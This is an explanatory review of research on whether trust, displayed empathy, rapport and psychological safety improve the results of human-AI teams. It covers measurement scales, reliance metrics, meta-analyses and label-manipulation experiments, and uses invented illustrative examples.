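# Trust, empathy and rapport in human-AI collaboration: what the evidence shows

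## What the claim says and where it came from

In human-AI collaboration, one or more people and one or more AI systems work on a shared task, and each can contribute to the result. Researchers call such a group a human-AI team. For example, a programmer and a coding agent may write software together, or a radiologist and an image-reading system may settle on a diagnosis. Much of the research on these teams borrows from the psychology of human groups, which is the source of the idea that people work well with an AI system only if they trust it, feel understood by it and feel safe with it.

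Some researchers state the idea outright. Schmutz, Outland and colleagues (2024) call trust "crucial for human-AI collaboration, similar to human-only teams" in *AI-teaming*, a review of the field. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, a survey of 53 experimental papers by Hughes and Habli (2026), quotes a recent definition of human-AI teaming that lists trust as something a team must have. Designers have acted on a similar belief. According to *The effects of human-like social cues on social responses* (2025), they commonly give chatbots human-like social cues to win users' acceptance, though it is still unclear when this works. The claim, however, is about the quality of the work, which is different from users' acceptance.

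### Four ideas in one office

In an invented example, Dana works in the claims department of an insurance company. Each month she and two colleagues report on what the company has paid out. An AI agent (a program that carries out multi-step tasks on its own) collects the figures and drafts the tables.

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a partner who could let them down. Dana trusts the agent if she is willing to send out its tables knowing that she would be held responsible for a wrong total. Her trust is cognitive if it rests on the agent's record of correct totals, and affective if it rests on a bond, a sense that the agent looks after her. Researchers distinguish trust from reliance, which here is the act of sending the tables. With an hour to the deadline, Dana may rely on an agent she does not trust.

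Displayed empathy means words or behaviour that show recognition of another's feelings, whatever lies behind them. For example, Dana tells an AI agent that she is dreading a meeting with her director. The agent replies that this is understandable after last month's corrections and offers to rehearse the hard questions with her. A researcher can study how that reply affects Dana without deciding whether the agent feels anything.

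Rapport is a shared sense of ease, attention and connection that develops between partners as they interact. It takes more than one kind reply, but after three months Dana and the agent may have a shorthand and a running joke about the column nobody understands. The word "shared" is hard to apply to an agent, because a researcher can ask Dana whether she feels at ease but has no comparable way to check the agent's side.

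Psychological safety is the belief that one can speak up, ask for help or admit a mistake in a team without being punished or humiliated. Dana discovers that last month she counted a batch of claims twice. Whether she tells the team depends on what she expects to happen if she does. The agent may now affect that expectation, for instance if it keeps a log that her director reads.

Trust, empathy, rapport and psychological safety do not always occur together. Dana may trust the agent's arithmetic but find it charmless, or enjoy its company and still check every figure. Its replies may be full of sympathy while she keeps quiet about the double count. Trust is her attitude to a partner, empathy is a feature of the partner's replies, rapport belongs to the relationship, and psychological safety is a belief about the group. Edmondson (1999), in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work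 Teams*, the study that established the term for teams, made a similar distinction: trust is an expectation about what others will do, while psychological safety is a climate that includes trust and goes beyond it. She also distinguished psychological safety from cohesion, since close-knit groups can be the least willing to disagree.

People also speak more loosely of "psychological security", meaning that a worker does not feel threatened by the AI or fear that it will replace them. The two terms share an origin. Edmondson traced psychological safety to 1965 work by Edgar Schein and Warren Bennis, who argued that people need it to feel secure and able to change. But a worker can have one without the other. Dana's team might forgive every mistake while she expects to lose her job to the agent by spring, and a colleague with a guaranteed post might have no fear of the agent but still never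 admit an error. A researcher who finds that an AI makes people feel replaceable has therefore not measured psychological safety.

### What research on human teams found

Edmondson studied 51 teams at an American office furniture manufacturer with about 5,000 employees. She gave 427 team members a questionnaire with seven statements about safety, such as "It is safe to take a risk on this team". She also collected ratings of the teams from 135 managers who received their work. She calculated correlations between the team averages. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that two things do not vary together in any regular way.

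Psychological safety correlated at .80 with members' own reports of learning behaviour, such as asking for feedback and discussing errors. It correlated at .60 with outside managers' ratings of learning and at .47 with their ratings of performance. The weaker correlations with the managers' ratings are a reason to distrust the .80, because people tend to give similar answers to two sets of questions on the same form. The .47 matters most for the claim, and it is still substantial.

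Edmondson argued that feeling safe improves work indirectly, by letting people do socially risky things that improve the work. When she put safety and learning behaviour into one statistical model of performance, learning behaviour was still associated with performance, but safety's own contribution was no longer distinguishable from zero. In one production team she studied, members used to respond to workers further down the line who told them they had left drips on a part by looking for those workers' faults. "Now, we don't think anything of it", one member told her. "We just fix it."

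That middle step makes it hard to apply the finding to AI. Dana takes a risk when she admits an error to people because they can think less of her or block a promotion. If an AI agent does neither, there may be no risk for psychological safety to reduce, at least when she talks to it alone. Edmondson also expected learning behaviour to matter little when the task is tightly specified, as many tasks people give to AI are.

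She acknowledged that all the teams worked for one company and that, because she surveyed them at one time, she could not show what caused what. Safety and learning may increase each other. If someone admits a mistake and nothing bad happens, the next admission is easier. She also thought that such beliefs form through a team's history and "cannot take shape in the laboratory in a meaningful way", which is a problem for any experiment in which a person meets an AI agent for half an hour. Later research has found broadly the same associations, but smaller ones. State of Michigan's *Questions about Psychological Safety Answered*, which summarises a 2017 meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) by Frazier and colleagues, reports that most of the expected relationships held and that many were moderate.

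The evidence base is larger for trust. In *Trust and team performance*, de Jong, Dirks and Gillespie (2016) pooled 112 studies covering 7,763 teams and found a correlation of .30 between trust within a team and its performance, which means the two measures share about 9 per cent of their variation (.30 squared). The relationship held for both cognitive and affective trust, and it remained after the researchers controlled for the team's past performance. Its strength depended on how much members needed one another to do the job.

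In *Team trust and team performance*, Morrissette pooled 84 studies of 5,582 real teams in education and business and found a correlation of .34 between trust and performance, or .40 after correcting for imprecise questionnaires. The studies differed from one another by more than chance would explain. In *Trust and performance in business teams*, Morrissette (2020) reports similar variation in companies, where single studies range from very weak correlations to very strong ones, and objects that de Jong and colleagues had treated teams, firms and whole school districts as equivalent. Trust and performance do go together in human teams, but how closely varies a great deal from one setting to another.

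### Computers as social actors

This applies to AI only if people treat machines somewhat as they treat one another. In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and his collaborators at Stanford University produced evidence that they do. Their research programme, "computers are social actors", repeated social psychology experiments with a computer in place of one of the people.

The best-known experiment, from 1994, tested whether people are polite to computers. A computer taught students some facts, tested them and then displayed praise for its own teaching. Some students rated the lesson on that same machine and others on an identical machine in the next room. People tend to be kinder when they give an opinion of someone face to face, and the students gave the lesson a higher average rating on the same machine (5.6) than on the other (4.5).

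Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996), in *Can computers be teammates?*, studied collaboration more directly. They asked 56 undergraduates to rank twelve objects by their usefulness for surviving in a desert, exchange views with a computer about each object, and then rank the objects again. The researchers told half the students that they would receive the same evaluation as the computer, and the other half that only their own work would count. They also told half the students that they were on a "blue team" with a "blue computer", while the rest worked as individuals.

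Students who expected the shared evaluation felt more like part of a team, thought the computer's information was better and friendlier, and moved their final rankings further towards the computer's, although everyone saw the same text on the screen. The team label had no significant effect on any of the seven measures.

The program derived the computer's ranking from each student's own list by a fixed rule, not from expert opinion, so an object the student had put second came back as fifth. Moving towards that ranking could make a list better or worse. Nass and colleagues showed that a sense of being in a team makes people more open to a machine's influence. They reported how far students moved, but not how good the final lists were, so the study doesn't show whether that influence helped.

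The older results may not hold for every machine or every generation. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the politeness experiment with 132 people, where the original comparison had about ten in each group. She found no difference, with a score of 5.7 on both the same machine and the other one. Her explanation is that people respond socially to technology while it is new to them. She also allowed that today's participants may have been polite on both machines because they assume that all computers share data. The preprint *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect* reports that adults under 30 no longer show the effect, while older ones, especially those aged 43 to 51, still do. An earlier paper, Shechtman and Horowitz's *Media Inequality in Conversation*, challenged the view that talking with a computer program is much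 like talking with a person.

A chatbot that remembers its user and answers in fluent prose may well draw stronger social responses than a 1990s workstation did. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) makes the more cautious point that the original experiments used single sessions with machines that followed fixed rules, so they don't show what happens when a system adapts to a person over months.

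### Teammate or tool

How much of the human-team research applies to AI depends partly on whether an AI system is a partner or a tool to the person using it. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) traces the dispute over this question to two visions from the 1960s. In J. C. R. Licklider's "man-computer symbiosis", the machine is a partner in decisions, while Douglas Engelbart planned to augment the human intellect with systems that people control. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, the most prominent heir to Engelbart's side, rejects the teammate metaphor and wants AI to be a "supertool".

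The main practical argument for "tool" is responsibility. In the interviews with designers and developers in *To LLM, or Not to LLM* (2026), people became uneasy when a language model started to feel like a collaborator, because it was no longer clear who was responsible for the outcome. Some delayed or avoided using systems that were technically capable of the work. There is also a scientific argument. Hughes and Habli sorted their 53 papers into five different types of team. In one paper, a person and a face-recognition system decided whom to let into a building. In another, two people and an AI flew photographic reconnaissance. Hughes and Habli doubt that findings from one type of team can be safely applied to another. Schmutz and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the idea of AI teammates, concede that many of the "team members" in experiments are really tools.

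However, some AI agents now take on work without waiting for each instruction and stay with a group over time, unlike simple tools. The interviewed designers found the teammate idea useful for brainstorming and early design, where nothing was final. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026) uses "teammate" for this growing class of systems but states that the word does not imply they are persons.

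Part of the disagreement comes from treating separate questions as one. *Tool or Team-Mate?*, a summary by the German research centre RC Trust of a November 2026 conference paper, distinguishes what a system does, what responsibility it ought to have, and how people experience it. Someone can believe that an agent must never carry responsibility and still expect workers to treat it as a colleague. The claim about trust and rapport depends mostly on how people experience the agent, so it can be tested without settling the other two questions. The 1996 experiment suggests that this experience depends more on whether people share an outcome with the machine than on what the machine is called.

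### What "prerequisite" could mean

People who call trust or rapport a prerequisite for working with AI may have any of three things in mind.

They may mean that trust is a necessary condition, so the collaboration fails without enough of it. This is the strongest reading and the easiest to refute, since a group of people who distrust an AI system and still do good work with it would disprove it. A trivial version is true, because someone who never opens the agent's tables gets no benefit from them, but that is a point about reliance, not trust. Dana can use the tables, distrust them and check each line, and the report may be the better for it. The claim also becomes untestable if trust is part of what makes a group a human-AI team, as in the definition that Hughes and Habli quote, because then no human-AI team can lack trust.

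Or they may mean that teams can manage without trust or rapport, but that more of either leads to better results on average. Most attempts to make AI systems friendlier seem to rest on this assumption.

On the third reading, trust is a by-product of successful collaboration, not a prerequisite for it. People come to trust what has worked, and they feel at ease with a partner who makes the job go well. Making the agent better at the job will therefore increase trust, while improving only its manners will make people feel better about the same work.

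All three readings predict that trust and performance rise and fall together, so a correlation of .30 does not distinguish between them. De Jong and colleagues found that the link remains after controlling for past performance, which is evidence against the pure by-product reading, at least for human teams. It is weaker evidence that trust causes better performance, because something else, such as good management, could raise both trust and later results.

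An experiment can separate the readings if it varies the AI's manner and competence independently and assigns people to the versions at random. One group might get a warm agent and another a plain one, both giving the same facts and making the same errors. Two more groups would get a warm agent and a plain one that are both more accurate.

| Reading | Warmer agent, same accuracy | More accurate agent, same manner | What would count against it |
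|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary condition | Results improve if trust was too low before | Little gain while trust stays too low | Good results from people with low trust |
| Helpful cause | Trust and results both rise | Results rise, partly through trust | Trust rises and results do not |
| By-product | Trust may rise, results do not | Results rise and trust follows | Results rise because trust did |

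Such an experiment must also allow for a fourth outcome, that greater warmth makes the work worse because people accept errors they would otherwise have caught. To detect this, researchers need an agent that is sometimes wrong and a way to score the work that doesn't rely on participants' opinions of it. They must also check that the warm version raised trust, because otherwise they couldn't interpret a finding of no difference in the work. Running several rounds would help show whether trust changes before or after results do.

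Sample size also matters. For her two-group replication, Heyselaar calculated that she needed 128 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation (the usual spread of scores in a group). Detecting smaller effects takes more people, and so does testing whether warmth matters more when the agent is accurate. A study with twenty people in each group that finds no gain from a friendly agent is therefore weak evidence for the by-product reading.

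## How trust, empathy, rapport and results are measured

To find out whether trust or rapport improves work with an AI, researchers have to measure people's attitudes to the AI separately from the quality of the work. They nearly always measure attitudes with a questionnaire. Participants rate their agreement with statements such as "I can trust the system", usually from 1 to 7, and the researcher averages the ratings.

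A fixed set of such statements is a scale. Before relying on one, researchers should validate it, which means checking that people answer its statements consistently and that scores change when the attitude changes. A scale can pass these checks for one kind of partner and fail them for another. This risk is common in research on AI because, according to *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), researchers developed most trust scales to study trust between people.

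### Scales for trust

Researchers most often measure trust in AI with a scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000 for automated systems in general. They asked university students how closely certain words related to trust in general, trust between people and trust in automated systems, then grouped the words into twelve clusters and built the scale from those. It includes both favourable statements ("The system is reliable") and unfavourable ones ("The system is deceptive"). Jian and colleagues did not validate the scale, according to *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023).

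*To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski and Brühlmann, 2024) tested the scale with AI by having 1,485 people watch and rate interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy systems. The answers formed two groups, one for trust and one for distrust, when they should have risen and fallen together if the scale measured one thing. A single average can therefore mislead. Dana, the claims worker from the invented example, might find her agent reliable but be wary of it, and get the same middling score as a colleague with no opinion. Because participants watched the AI and did not work with it, the study is better evidence about first impressions than about trust that develops over months.

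Many experimenters use shorter questionnaires. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, adapted four statements from research on buyers, sellers and online shops, including "I trust the AI to keep my best interests in mind." Participants' answers to the four statements were consistent with each other (0.89 on a measure where 1 is perfect consistency). But this doesn't show that people mean the same thing when they say an AI keeps their best interests in mind as when they say it about a salesperson.

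The best-known scale that separates cognitive from affective trust also comes from research on people. Daniel McAllister published it in 1995 after surveying managers about their colleagues. One cognitive item is "This person approaches his/her job with professionalism and dedication", and one affective item is "We can both freely share our ideas, feelings, and hopes." It is unclear what "both" would mean if the colleague were an AI agent. In 2000, Madsen and Gregor wrote a scale for computer systems that help people make decisions. Its affective items include whether users would feel "a sense of loss" if the system became unavailable, but someone might agree with that simply because the system is useful.

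Shang, Hsieh and Shah built a 27-item scale for AI agents in 2024. People rate the agent on a scale between pairs of opposite adjectives, some about competence and reliability and others about care and empathy. This avoids statements about a mutual relationship but creates another ambiguity, because a person can describe an agent's manner as caring without feeling any bond with it.

All these scales measure a person's opinion of the whole system, and researchers often collect it only once, at the end. Schemmer and colleagues asked about trust after participants had made sixteen decisions with the AI. By then, the answers may partly reflect how the session seemed to go, so it is hard to tell whether trust led to good work or resulted from it.

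### Scales for safety, empathy, rapport and teamwork

Members of a safe team would disagree with some of the seven statements in Edmondson's psychological safety scale, such as "If you make a mistake on this team, it is often held against you." Researchers reverse the scores on those statements before averaging. Edmondson validated the scale with human teams, and anyone who uses it on a team with an AI agent must decide whether "this team" includes the agent. Dana's answer might depend on whether she was thinking of her colleagues or the agent's log. Another statement is about whether teammates value and use one's skills. If an agent takes over Dana's tables, she could give that statement a lower score without being any more afraid to admit an error.

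Researchers can borrow empathy measures from medicine, such as the CARE measure, which Stewart Mercer and colleagues published in 2004. Patients use it to rate how well a doctor did at such things as "showing care and compassion". The Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale, which Schmidmaier and colleagues published in 2024, is designed for rating systems. Its ten statements include "The system considered my mental state" and "I trusted the system", so any correlation between this empathy score and trust is partly due to the score including trust.

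Both instruments measure how much empathy a person perceives, not how much the agent displays. Two people can rate the same reply differently, and a person who likes the agent's answers may credit it with more understanding. To check whether one version of an agent displays more empathy than another, researchers also need raters or software to code the replies.

Some measures of rapport come from psychotherapy research. Horvath and Greenberg's Working Alliance Inventory, from 1989, measures the bond between a client and a therapist and their agreement on goals and tasks. Clients rate statements such as "I believe my therapist likes me." Timothy Bickmore and Rosalind Picard later used the inventory with Laura, an animated exercise adviser that people talked to over about a month. For robots, Nomura and Kanda published a scale in 2016 that measures the rapport people expect to have with one.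 Ting-Han Lin and colleagues later developed a scale with separate scores for connection and coordination. It was validated with robots, which, unlike text-based agents, share a space with people and move in time with them. When these scales are used with a robot or software agent, only the person fills them in.

Hoegl and Gemuenden's 2001 survey of teamwork quality measures communication, coordination, balance of contributions, mutual support, effort and cohesion. A sample item is "There was frequent communication within the team." They validated it with 145 German software teams and found that better teamwork was associated with better performance, most strongly when team members rated the performance themselves. The study did not include AI partners, and some items mean something different when a teammate is an AI. For example, a person may communicate frequently with an AI agent because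 they have to keep correcting the same column of a table.

### Counting what people do with advice

Reliance is an act, so researchers can observe it. In the usual experiment, a person answers a question, sees the AI's answer and may then change their own. Of the 22 experiments reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), 20 used this multi-step design. The initial answer lets researchers see whether the advice changed anything. But people may cling to an answer they have already given, as Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge.

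*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for two common measures. The agreement fraction is the share of all final decisions that match the AI's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person adopts the AI's answer. For numerical estimates, researchers often use the weight of advice, which is how far the person moves towards the AI's estimate as a share of the initial gap between the two estimates. If Dana first estimates 400 claims, the agent estimates 500, and she settles on 475, the weight is 0.75. Researchers can also measure delegation, the share of tasks a person hands over entirely. Delegation resembles much real work with AI agents, but the person gives no initial answer, so it is harder to tell what they would have done alone.

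None of these measures shows whether people were right to accept the advice. Suppose a person and an AI each answer 100 questions. Alone, the person gets 70 right and the AI gets 80. They give the same answer on 60 questions, and 55 of those answers are right. On the other 40, the AI is right on 25 and the person on 15. After seeing the AI's answers, the person switches to them on 20 of the 25 questions where only the AI is right and on 5 of the 15 where only the person is right. The team then gets 55 + 20 + 10 = 85 right.

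If a friendlier agent with the same answers earns more trust, and the person switches on 24 of the 25 and 14 of the 15, the score is 55 + 24 + 1 = 80.

| | Before | With greater trust |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements in which the person accepts the AI's answer | 25 of 40 | 38 of 40 |
| Correct AI answers accepted | 20 of 25 | 24 of 25 |
| Wrong AI answers resisted | 10 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
| Team's score | 85 | 80 |

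Acceptance rose by half but the result fell, because nine of the thirteen extra switches introduced an error and only four corrected one. The team now does exactly as well as the AI alone.

Schemmer and colleagues' measures capture the difference. Both leave out questions on which the person and the AI agreed from the start.

- **Relative AI reliance** = correct switches to the AI ÷ questions where the person was at first wrong and the AI right.
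- **Relative self-reliance** = correct refusals to switch ÷ questions where the person was at first right and the AI wrong.

In the example, relative AI reliance rises from 0.80 to 0.96 while relative self-reliance falls from 0.67 to 0.07. Reliance is perfectly appropriate when both are 1. Schemmer and colleagues also show that the team beats the AI exactly when the AI errors the person resists outnumber the correct AI answers the person rejects. Before the change these numbers were 10 and 5, so the team finished five points above the AI. Afterwards they were 1 and 1, so it only matched the AI.

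Accepting more of an AI's advice can also improve results. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, proved that when people cannot tell good advice from bad, and the AI is right more than half the time, their expected score rises steadily with acceptance but never passes the AI's own. If the person in the example had switched to the AI's answer on a random 25 of the 40 disagreements, the expected score would have been about 76, and switching on 38 would have raised it to 79.5. An agent that wins more trust should therefore help people who cannot judge its answers, but it can hurt people who can.

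If an AI is right 90 per cent of the time, a person who accepts less than 80 per cent of its recommendations must do worse than the AI, however well they choose which to accept. This gives some support to the idea that collaboration has a minimum requirement, but the requirement is reliance. Accepting too much also limits performance. A person who accepts 98 per cent of the answers of an AI that is right 80 per cent of the time can score at most 82 per cent.

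The pattern in the invented example appears faintly in real data. Schemmer and colleagues had 200 people judge whether hotel reviews were fake, with advice from an AI that was wrong on half of the reviews. People with more trust in the AI switched to its correct advice more often and resisted its wrong advice less often. Both links were small (standardised coefficients of 0.06 and −0.05). The study did not manipulate trust, so it doesn't establish that trust caused them. People are also barely better than chance at this task, so they had little skill of their own to set aside by trusting the AI.

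Scoring right and wrong advice separately can change how researchers interpret an improvement. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. There was no evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

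Researchers have not settled on one definition of over-reliance, either. Raees and Papangelis found three approaches in their 22 experiments. Ten used what they call the traditional view, in which anyone who ends up with the AI's wrong answer has over-relied, even if they had chosen it before seeing the advice. Another ten followed Schemmer and colleagues. Two used a "dominance" view, which classifies every combination of first answer, advice and final answer by whether the AI's influence helped or harmed. In the 100-question example, before trust rises, the AI is wrong on 20 questions and the person ends up with its answer on 10 of them. The over-reliance rate is 50 per cent on the traditional view and 33 per cent (5 out of 15) by Schemmer and colleagues' method.

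### Why answers and actions differ

Questionnaire scores only partly predict reliance. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's self-reported reliance on an AI correlated at .425 with how often they followed its recommendations, which leaves about 82 per cent of the variation in behaviour unexplained. People who used the evidence underlying the advice tended to report relying on the AI less.

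Trust and reliance differ partly because factors other than trust also affect reliance. Schoeffer and colleagues point to time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence, and conclude that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance. For example, an expert may trust an agent in general but reject its answer on a case she knows well.

Convenience may also lead people to rely more on a partner they trust less. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), a study using interviews and think-aloud sessions, students said that they trusted human experts more than AI but relied on AI more. The researchers suggest that students judged experts to be more knowledgeable but found them socially harder to turn to. These findings come from what students reported, and the study did not count what they did over a term.

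Making people more aware of an AI's faults may not change their behaviour much. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment with three interventions meant to improve how people rely on language models. Each reduced over-reliance in at least some versions, but they generally did not improve appropriate reliance. Some participants became more confident after making poor decisions.

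Behavioural measures also have limits. Of Raees and Papangelis's 22 experiments, 20 used novices, mostly crowd workers, and seven used simulated AI systems. Most recorded reliance in one-off sessions, although trust and reliance can change with experience. The formulas work only for tasks with a right answer. When Dana and an agent draft a letter to a customer, several versions may be good. Researchers must then ask independent judges to grade the letter, and the share of the agent's words that Dana keeps is a poor measure of its quality.

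### Two standards of success

Once researchers have scored the work, they must decide what to compare the score with. The easier standard is that the person does better with the AI than alone, which *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) calls human augmentation. The harder standard, which the paper calls human-AI synergy, is that the team does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. In the 100-question example, a score of 85 meets both standards, while 80 meets only the easier one.

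The appropriate standard depends on the choice an organisation faces. Where the law or safety requires a person to make the decision, augmentation is often the relevant test. Where the AI could do the job unaided, adding a person has reduced accuracy if the team scores below the AI alone, although the person may still be worth including to prevent rare, very serious errors. Both comparisons use averages, so some researchers also fit a statistical model that separately estimates each person's ability alone and with an AI.

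Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, human-AI teams did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations but worse than the better of the two partners working alone by 0.23. Teams beat the better partner by 0.46 when that partner was the human and fell short of it by 0.54 when it was the AI.

Vaccaro and colleagues discuss a set of experiments in which the AI was 73 per cent accurate on each task. On bird photographs, people alone scored 81 per cent and the team scored 90, better than either alone. On fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55 per cent and the team scored 69, better than the people but worse than the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. If so, well-placed trust helps, and raising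 trust across the board would not have the same effect.

That analysis covers mostly older kinds of AI, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that its later studies, from 2022 and 2023, show no overall gain or loss against the stronger partner. Results also varied by task. Teams lost 0.27 on decisions between fixed options but gained 0.19 on tasks such as writing or making images, though that second estimate is too uncertain to rule out no gain. Only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks, where generative AI has since become much more capable.

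Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI. Their AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. By October 26, 2026, the agents had collected 1,955 results from 420 peer-reviewed papers, nearly all of them new to the analysis. As in the earlier analysis, teams beat people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but fell short of the stronger partner, by 0.35. Removing outlying experiments reduced the shortfall to 0.20.

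There is much less evidence for the shortfall than for the gain. Only 171 of the 1,955 results, from 54 experiments, included a score for the AI working alone, which is needed to test for synergy. Results also varied greatly between experiments, and smaller experiments reported larger gains over people alone, which may mean that small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. People checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, so it is likely to lag behind the newest models.

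Teams did better against both standards when people and AI divided the labour. This is an association across studies, and experiments that divide the work may differ in other ways. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) did not code participants' trust in the AI or their rapport with it, so the pooled results cannot show whether more trusting teams did better.

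## Teams that trust an AI teammate less than a human one

One way to test whether trust improves teamwork is to change how much people trust a teammate by changing only the teammate's label. Georganta and Ulfert (2024), in *My colleague is an AI! Trust differences between AI and human teammates*, asked 127 people, most of them students, to imagine being the marketing expert in a five-person team organising a book tour at a publishing company. Some weeks in, the team's data analyst moved to another project and was replaced by Dawn, whose online portfolio listed a data-analysis prize, praise from former colleagues and three strengths. The study introduced Dawn to 68 people as a "data analyst" and to the other 59 as a "data analyst AI agent", with no other differences.

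The AI label made Dawn seem less trustworthy (3.75 against 4.02 on a five-point scale). Affective trust was also lower for the AI (3.58 against 4.02), by about half a standard deviation. Cognitive trust hardly differed (4.24 for the AI and 4.28 for the human). Georganta and Ulfert suggest this is because people judged Dawn's competence from the portfolio, which gave both versions the same record.

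They also measured what they call trust behaviour. Participants chose how the team should divide its tasks and how it should react when the author asked for a different tour. Letting a supervisor hand out the tasks counted as low trust, and deciding together counted as high trust. The AI label made no difference to these choices, but they are weak evidence about reliance. They concerned the whole team, not Dawn in particular, and nobody did any work with Dawn. The average score was also only 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 4, which left little room for the AI label to lower it.

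### The same partner under two labels

In a companion paper, Georganta and Ulfert's *Would you trust an AI team member?* (2024), real teams designed a fitness app, once for students and once for people over 65. They met online for an hour or more and communicated only by text chat. For each version, they chose among three options for each of six features, such as how often the app should send reminders. Each member had facts that the others lacked, and only one option fitted those facts, so teams did well by sharing what they knew. A team scored between 0 and 6 points depending on how many of its twelve facts it used, and members earned up to €6 on top of their base pay.

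In every team, the software developer was a person who had practised six rules for writing as a chatbot might, including "Stick to the facts and avoid emotions". In some teams, the other members believed this person was an AI. Georganta and Ulfert used this approach, called a Wizard of Oz design, because AI systems could not yet hold a natural conversation when they ran the study. It also meant that the label was the main difference between the two groups, since the developers in both had the same training.

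The first experiment had 247 pairs, and the second had 106 teams of three (318 people). The table gives the other members' trust in the developer, on a five-point scale, and the team's performance.

| | Developer presented as an AI | Developer presented as a human |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs: cognitive trust | 3.95 | 4.25 |
| Pairs: affective trust | 3.40 | 3.51 |
| Pairs: performance | 13.82 | 13.91 |
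| Teams of three: cognitive trust | 3.93 | 3.95 |
| Teams of three: affective trust | 3.21 | 3.44 |
| Teams of three: performance | 16.91 | 16.93 |

Only the difference in the first row is statistically significant. The performance figures appear to include each person's base pay, €9 in the first experiment and €12 in the second. If so, every group scored between 4.8 and 5 points out of 6. In the pairs, people also identified less with their team when they thought the developer was an AI (4.66 versus 5.23 on a seven-point scale).

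Hedrih (2024) summarised the two experiments for the press in *Trust in human vs AI teammates depends on team size, study finds*. The headline overstates the findings, because Georganta and Ulfert did not randomly assign people to pairs or threes, and the gap in affective trust was wider in the teams of three (0.23) than in the pairs (0.11).

The experiments also differ in which kind of trust was lower. People who read about Dawn felt less of a bond with the AI but thought it just as competent. People who worked in pairs had less confidence in the AI's competence, with no clear difference in the bond. Georganta and Ulfert suggest that people may expect more of an AI than of a person and then feel let down. The developers who played the AI also trusted their partner less than the other developers did, although the partner was human in both groups. Pretending to be a machine may have changed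 how they experienced the session.

### How much the equal results prove

The pairs with the supposed AI trusted their teammate less but did not do noticeably worse. This counts against the strictest version of the "necessary condition" reading, in which a human-AI team needs as much trust as a human team to do as well. But trust in these pairs averaged 3.95 out of 5, so most people still thought the developer competent and reliable. If teams fail only when trust drops below some minimum, these teams may never have come near it.

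The results are even weaker evidence on whether trust improves performance. In human teams, de Jong and colleagues found a correlation of .30 between trust and performance. The label lowered cognitive trust in the pairs by about 0.36 standard deviations. If the correlation were entirely causal and carried over to AI, that drop would lower performance by 0.36 × 0.30, or about 0.11 standard deviations. The pairs with the supposed AI did worse by about 0.06 standard deviations.

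An experiment with 247 pairs has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a performance gap of about 0.36 standard deviations. With the 106 teams of three, the gap would have to be about 0.55 standard deviations for the same chance. Both gaps are roughly half a point out of six. Detecting a loss of 0.11 standard deviations would take about 1,300 pairs in each group. Georganta and Ulfert would therefore probably have found "no difference" in performance whether or not trust helps.

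In the pairs, cognitive trust was weakly correlated with better performance (.18), while affective trust was not (.04). In the teams of three, the correlation between trust in teammates and performance was −.03. People in the pairs rated their trust after the last round, so the .18 may partly reflect sessions that had gone smoothly.

Distrust also had little chance to affect the outcome of the task, because all the developer's facts were true and there were no errors to catch or miss. Georganta and Ulfert removed 18 pairs and 11 teams of three that had barely used the chat. That is reasonable in a study of how trust forms through conversation, but if distrust led anyone to ignore the supposed AI, their team was among the most likely to be removed. The participants were students with an average age of 24, though they also worked about 17 or 18 hours a week, and they met their teammates only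 once.

Even so, Georganta and Ulfert advise designers to have AI teammates communicate their abilities, integrity and care for the team, and managers to stress what people and AI have in common. Their results give some reason to think this would raise trust, but none to think it would raise performance. In the Dawn paper, they say that researchers do not yet know how affective trust affects human-AI teamwork.

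### Warm or competent

People judge others mainly on warmth, or whether someone means well, and competence, or whether they can do what they intend. When people choose human colleagues, they tend to prefer "lovable fools" to "competent jerks". In *Social perception in Human-AI teams* (2023), Harris-Watson, Larson and colleagues asked whether this preference also holds for AI.

First, 536 people each watched one of eight videos of an AI and imagined it joining a team they knew. The AIs included IBM's Watson, a commercial robot called Pepper and a robot from a *Star Wars* film. Then 185 people worked in teams of two or three on problem-solving and creative tasks with "Vero", a supposed AI played by a hidden person. The researchers varied Vero's script. Phrases about the task made it seem more competent, and phrases about teamwork made it seem warmer.

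In the live teams, perceived competence strongly predicted how far people recognised and used Vero's knowledge (a coefficient of 0.62), while warmth added almost nothing (0.02). Competence also predicted acceptance of Vero as a teammate much better than warmth did (0.58 against 0.17). Considered alone, warmth predicted the use of Vero's knowledge (0.35), but this link vanished after accounting for competence, because people who found Vero warm also tended to find it competent. People who watched the videos gave warmth more weight (0.24 against 0.58 for competence). Warmth may matter more when people have not yet seen an AI work.

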